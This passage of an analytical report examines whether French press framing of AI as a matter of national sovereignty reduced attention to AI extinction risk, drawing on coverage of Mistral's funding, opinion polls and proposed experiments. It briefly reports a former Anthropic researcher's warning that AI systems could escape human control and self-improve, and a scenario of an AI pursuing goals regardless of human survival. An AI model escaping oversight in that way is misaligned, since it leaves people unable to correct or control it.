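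Spain also has a state-backed start-up, Multiverse Computing in San Sebastián, which compresses AI models to make them cheaper to run. It raised €189 million in June 2025, partly from the Spanish government. But it mostly works with models that others have developed, so it is a weaker symbol of independence than a company that trains its own.

**Romania**, with about 19 million people, shows how the frame can reach a country through foreign politics. On 14 June 2026, HotNews took its headline about the "AI war" from a line by Gabriel Attal in the French presidential campaign. Attal was using the withdrawal of Anthropic's models to argue for French and European independence. HotNews ran the line even though Romania has no comparable company to defend.

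## Whether the sovereignty frame reduced attention to extinction risk

The sovereignty frame could have reduced attention to extinction risk by leading newspapers to publish fewer articles about it, by making their articles more dismissive, or by making the public less worried. One can happen without the others. For example, a newspaper that mocked the warnings every day would be covering them often, and its readers might still be worried.

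| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it | What exists for France |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer articles | Counts of articles about extinction risk, before and after the frame became more common | No count treats extinction risk separately |
| More dismissive articles | Coders' judgements of tone and of the reasons given | Individual headlines and quotations |
| Less public concern | The same question repeated over several years, and experiments with headlines | Separate polls with different questions |

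A count of articles about extinction risk would have to allow for the growth of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in one year, including 50 about extinction risk, and 3,000 two years later, including 90. The number of articles about extinction risk has almost doubled, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 5% to 3%, so one could say that attention has risen or that it has fallen.

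A method for such a count already exists. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to pick out articles that describe AI's effects, summarise the harmful ones and sort them into a standard list of risks. They covered only English-language articles from six countries, not including France. They could download only 31,252 of 178,172 articles, partly because of paywalls. Paywalls would also be a serious problem in France, where *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro* keep many articles for subscribers.

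An article's reason for dismissing the warnings about extinction risk matters as much as its tone, because only some objections depend on the sovereignty frame. Arthur Mensch's complaint about American companies is one that does, and newspapers often quote him because he runs Mistral. His complaint is some direct evidence that the frame gave sceptics an extra argument, but it doesn't show how often journalists adopted it.

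### What else could explain the change of 2025

Governments talked much less about extinction risk at the Paris summit of February 2025 than they had at Bletchley in 2023. It is harder to establish whether news coverage also changed, because the evidence is a handful of articles. If it did, the sovereignty frame is only one possible cause.

The change of government in Washington and the arrival of DeepSeek's cheap Chinese chatbot are other possible explanations. President Trump took office three weeks before the summit, and his officials reportedly insisted on leaving existential risk out of its final statement. DeepSeek persuaded many people that the race was still open. Both events were news everywhere, so they should have reduced attention to extinction risk in Belgium as well as in France.

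One test is to compare French newspapers with Belgian newspapers that publish in French. Suppose extinction's share of AI coverage fell from 6% to 3% in the French papers and from 6% to 5% in the Belgian ones. World events would explain about one point of the French fall, and the other two points would need a cause specific to France.

Neither Trump nor DeepSeek can explain the French government's own position, which Macron and the government's AI commission had set out by March 2024, ten months before Trump took office. They better explain why France met so little resistance from other governments. DeepSeek's influence is also partly tied to the sovereignty frame, because it made the claim that Europe could still build its own AI more believable.

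Before 2022, the more critical French newspapers wrote about present harms, such as facial recognition and threats to civil liberties, and articles about threats to humanity rarely involved anyone French. If extinction risk was always a minor subject in France, there was little coverage for the sovereignty frame to displace. But this older concern with present harms can't explain a fall in attention to extinction risk in 2025, and present harms didn't get much attention at the summit either.

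The most convincing explanation is that French reporters depend on governments and companies for AI news. In February 2025, ministers and chief executives announced investments, and journalists reported them. In September 2026, researchers at a leading American company warned about extinction, and France called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic before the UN Security Council. Extinction risk returned to the French news, even though politicians were still talking about sovereignty at least as much as before. If the sovereignty frame alone had pushed extinction risk out of the news in 2025, it should have done the same in 2026.

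However, the sovereignty frame may influence what officials choose to announce. A government that wants investors has a good reason to put them on the main stage and Yoshua Bengio in a side room. If that is what happened, the frame reduced coverage of extinction risk by influencing the summit's organisers, and journalists then wrote about the programme they were given.

### Mistral and Coxon in the same week

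Mistral announced its €3 billion on the morning of 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same day, warning that AI systems could escape meaningful human control as they learned to act and eventually improve themselves without people. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) write in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* that the resignation revived the debate about AI risk.

This coincidence is useful because French editors had to make room for a national success and a warning about human extinction at the same time. One story can crowd out another. In 2007 the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg showed that American television news covered natural disasters less when they coincided with events such as the Olympic Games.

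No one appears to have counted the French articles from that week, so it is unclear which story got more coverage. The articles do show how differently French outlets presented the two.

| | Mistral's funding | The warnings about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical headline | A statement: Mistral "raises" or "closes" a round | A question: could this really happen? |
| Original source | The company's press release | Present and former Anthropic researchers |
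| Other voices | Few in the quick reports | French commentators and academics |
| What the sceptical articles asked | Is Mistral still French? | Is the danger real, and who gains from the fear? |

On the morning of 10 September, the opinion site Atlantico asked whether AI gave everyone a 10% chance of being wiped off the face of the planet. Its article, *10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), appeared under the label "Apocalypse", with a photograph of about thirty humanoid robots demonstrating in Warsaw for the regulation of AI. The photograph suggests a film about robots, although Coxon's warning was about software.

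The headline also attributes the fears to the "dirigeants" (leaders) of Anthropic and OpenAI, while the summary below it refers to researchers. The difference matters to readers who already suspect company bosses of inventing the danger for profit.

Still, Atlantico took the subject seriously enough to publish a discussion with five commentators that takes 41 minutes to read. In a tally of articles, it would count the same as a five-paragraph report on Mistral's funding. The commentators included Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon turned entrepreneur and essayist, and the economist Julien Pillot, who regularly criticizes Europe's dependence on American technology. A French editor who wants a comment on extinction may therefore call the same person who comments on sovereignty. That person won't necessarily dismiss the danger, but a researcher who works on controlling advanced AI would know much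 more about it.

The first reports on Mistral quoted fewer independent sources, and Reuters quoted only the company's finance chief. But journalists can check whether a company has raised €3 billion, while nobody can confirm a forecast about the next ten years, so a question mark is reasonable in a headline about such a forecast. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that French journalists were more sceptical about extinction than about Mistral.

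Coverage of extinction risk continued well beyond that week. Euronews reported on 14 September that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, the technology site Clubic covered a poll on extinction on 26 September, and the union magazine NVO attacked the warnings on 1 October. On 3 October, Numerama republished *L’IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l’humanité* (2026), which examined five scenarios and first appeared in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Its summary mentions an AI that pursues its goals regardless of human survival, biological weapons and nuclear war, then suggests that the most credible danger may be unemployment, disinformation and social division.

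That summary plays down extinction risk without using the sovereignty frame. It shifts attention to present harms, as French critics of AI did long before Mistral was founded.

Clubic and Numerama both covered Mistral's funding on 8 September, and both covered extinction risk within a month. Mistral stayed in the news, with the Samsung agreement and then a new model in October. Coverage of both subjects appears to have grown, which is possible because editors can make room for more AI news by cutting articles on other topics.

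This evidence rules out only a very strong effect, in which news about a national champion completely displaces coverage of extinction risk. Coverage of Mistral could still have pushed Coxon down the page or delayed some articles by a week. The best test would compare the French press with French-language newspapers in Belgium and Switzerland, which had the same news but no comparable national AI company to cover.

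### What the French told pollsters

In September 2026, 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026). The British company Public First carried out the survey for Politico in France, Germany, Spain, Britain, Canada and the United States. Only the Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see such a risk.

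Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site that summarised Politico's results, gives the range for the six countries:

- 55% to 65% called the risk "almost inevitable", "substantial" or "moderate".
- 22% to 33% thought it was very low or didn't exist.
- 45.1% to 50.8% thought AI had developed far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks.
- 30.6% to 39.8% wanted more powerful models for the sake of their benefits.

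In every country, including France, more people wanted to slow AI down than to build more powerful models, since the ranges for those two answers don't overlap. But support for a slowdown passed half in only one country.

The 62.3% is less dramatic than it sounds, because "moderate" was the most common of the three answers it combines. On average across the six countries, 12% thought the destruction of humanity was almost inevitable, 24.5% called the risk substantial and 25.8% called it moderate. "Moderate" doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so one person might use it for a 1% chance and another for 30%. The decimal is also meaningless, since a national sample of about 1,000, the usual size for such polls, has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

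In the American part of the survey, conducted online from 13 to 15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik adds that 48% of Americans supported a pause in developing more advanced systems and 31% opposed one. When Public First asked about the conflict between safety and winning the race, 43% said they would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take more risk to keep its lead. The competitiveness frame had evidently persuaded many Americans, but not most.

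The French were more afraid of extinction than the Germans and Spaniards. One would expect the opposite if the sovereignty frame reduced that fear, because France has the best-known national champion of the three and probably the most prominent political debate about AI independence. The lowest national figure was 55%, about seven points below France, a larger gap than chance would normally produce with samples of 1,000.

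Three countries aren't enough to establish a pattern, and French people may just be more pessimistic about technology. The frame might even increase fear. When politicians describe AI as a war, or as something that could decide a nation's survival, they imply that it is extremely powerful. Some voters may believe them and worry about more than who owns it.

Fear of extinction also doesn't stop people from liking AI. In November, the German digital industry association Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reported that almost half of Germans feared AI could wipe out humanity, and that 92% wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems. Most still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. A government could therefore persuade people that AI is good for the country without making them less afraid of it.

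The other French polls covered something broader than extinction. On 9 May, *Le Figaro* published a survey by the polling company Odoxa with the consultancy Backbone, which found that AI was a major concern of the French, according to the aggregator Ground News' translation of the headline and summary (*Employment, Competitiveness, sovereignty*, 2026). In the headline, *Le Figaro* complained that the presidential campaign was neglecting employment, competitiveness and sovereignty, and didn't mention extinction. This shows what the newspaper considered important, but respondents who said AI worried them could have been thinking of jobs, American power or human extinction.

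A June survey by another company, Elabe, has the same problem. Of the 1,503 adults surveyed in mainland France, 54% saw AI primarily as a threat and 45% as an opportunity, Xinhua reported. Elabe published the results on 12 June, the day the US government restricted Anthropic's models, so the survey was too early to measure any reaction to that decision.

The evidence on change over time is slightly better. The polling company Ipsos has asked people in many countries whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who agreed rose by 10 percentage points in France and 12 in Germany, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A simple explanation for both increases is that millions of people in the two countries started using chatbots during those years. Mistral's rise is a less convincing explanation for the French increase, because Germany had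 no comparable success and its increase was slightly larger.

Leaders also failed to persuade the public on regulation. After the Paris summit, YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* found that majorities of 55% to 73% in seven EU countries, including France, considered effective regulation more important than encouraging AI development. Macron had just promised investors simpler rules. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that majorities in all 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024 already wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, so the support for regulation wasn't a sudden reaction to the summit.

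### Why a poll can't show what the press caused

The Politico survey recorded what people said in September 2026, but not what the same people would have said after reading different news, so it cannot show what effect the press had. Without the sovereignty frame, French concern might have been 75% or 55%, and the survey results are consistent with either.

Readers also choose their newspapers. If readers of *Les Échos* worried less about extinction than readers of *Libération*, the papers might have influenced them, or business people might both buy *Les Échos* and worry less. Editors respond to readers too, so public fear can cause coverage. And many people hear about AI from films, online videos, colleagues or chatbots.

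The American site Futurism ignored these difficulties. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented the Politico poll as proof that most Americans were "buying" what AI leaders told them about the technology destroying humanity. That may be true, but the poll came a week after a former Anthropic researcher had accused those leaders of acting irresponsibly, so some respondents may have been listening to the leaders' critics. The word "terrified" also overstates the views of respondents who chose "moderate".

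A series of polls with the same question is better evidence. In the United States, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. An average across both groups would have hidden that difference. The figures don't show whether liberals changed because of the news they read or because a conservative government was promoting AI. Nobody seems to have published a similar series for France.

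The timing of a poll can mislead too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduced its British results as a response to a week of warnings. People answer differently when a subject is on the front page, and the effect may fade within a month. Opinions in France may be especially changeable, because many people have no firm view of AI. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reported that 41% to 45% of respondents in France, Germany, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or didn't know when asked about AI's merits.

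Experiments solve most of these problems because the researcher decides who reads what. In the Zurich experiments on AI headlines, reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it, so news can affect this kind of fear, at least briefly. The experiments didn't include headlines about sovereignty.

A French experiment could use the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Half the participants would read an article presenting the withdrawal as proof of Europe's dependence, and the other half would read an equally long article about the security concern behind it. Both groups would then answer Politico's question about extinction. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 62% to 57%, which a university or a newspaper could afford. The experiment would measure the effect of one article, not of years of coverage,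 but it would be much better evidence than any French poll so far.

Few researchers have done work of this kind. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used ordinary surveys, while about 31 (12.4%) used survey experiments and about 8 (3.2%) analysed news media. They found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence, the technology that most extinction warnings are about. France isn't among the eight countries they list as the most studied.

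People may also ignore warnings about extinction for reasons unrelated to national politics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that prominent warnings had not clearly increased public interest in regulating AI, partly because people avoid reminders of death. If so, warnings could fail in France and Canada for the same reason. The September polls seem to weaken this argument, since people in every country surveyed were more likely to want a slowdown than more powerful models, but answering a poll takes far less effort than joining a campaign.

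### The complaint that the press spreads fear

Some French commentators think the press gives AI's dangers too much attention. The journalist Francis Pisani makes this case in *La peur, stratégie médiatique* ("Fear, a media strategy"), a newsletter written while Bruno Le Maire was economy minister. He blames mainstream media for the public's fear of AI, citing polls in which two-thirds of French people saw it as a threat. He argues that frightening headlines attract readers and advertising, that journalists fear AI will take their jobs, and that decades of films such as *Terminator* have prepared the audience.

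Pisani's commercial argument is plausible, but he doesn't count any articles, and the available counts don't support it, at least for the years before he wrote. Promise was more common than criticism in the médialab's French articles, and *Le Monde*'s headlines became slightly less anxious in tone after ChatGPT's release.

He could reply that a few alarming articles reach more people than hundreds of reports on start-ups. That may well be true, and counting articles can't refute it. A researcher would need readership figures for each article, which French publishers have but rarely disclose.

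Pisani advises readers to skip headlines that announce the end of the world or promise the end of all our troubles. He prefers investigations, experiments and concrete facts. Yet he also writes that the great question is whether humans will control machines or machines will control humans, which is close to Hinton and Bengio's worry. A reader who followed his advice strictly would have skipped Atlantico's headline of 10 September and missed a 41-minute discussion of that question.
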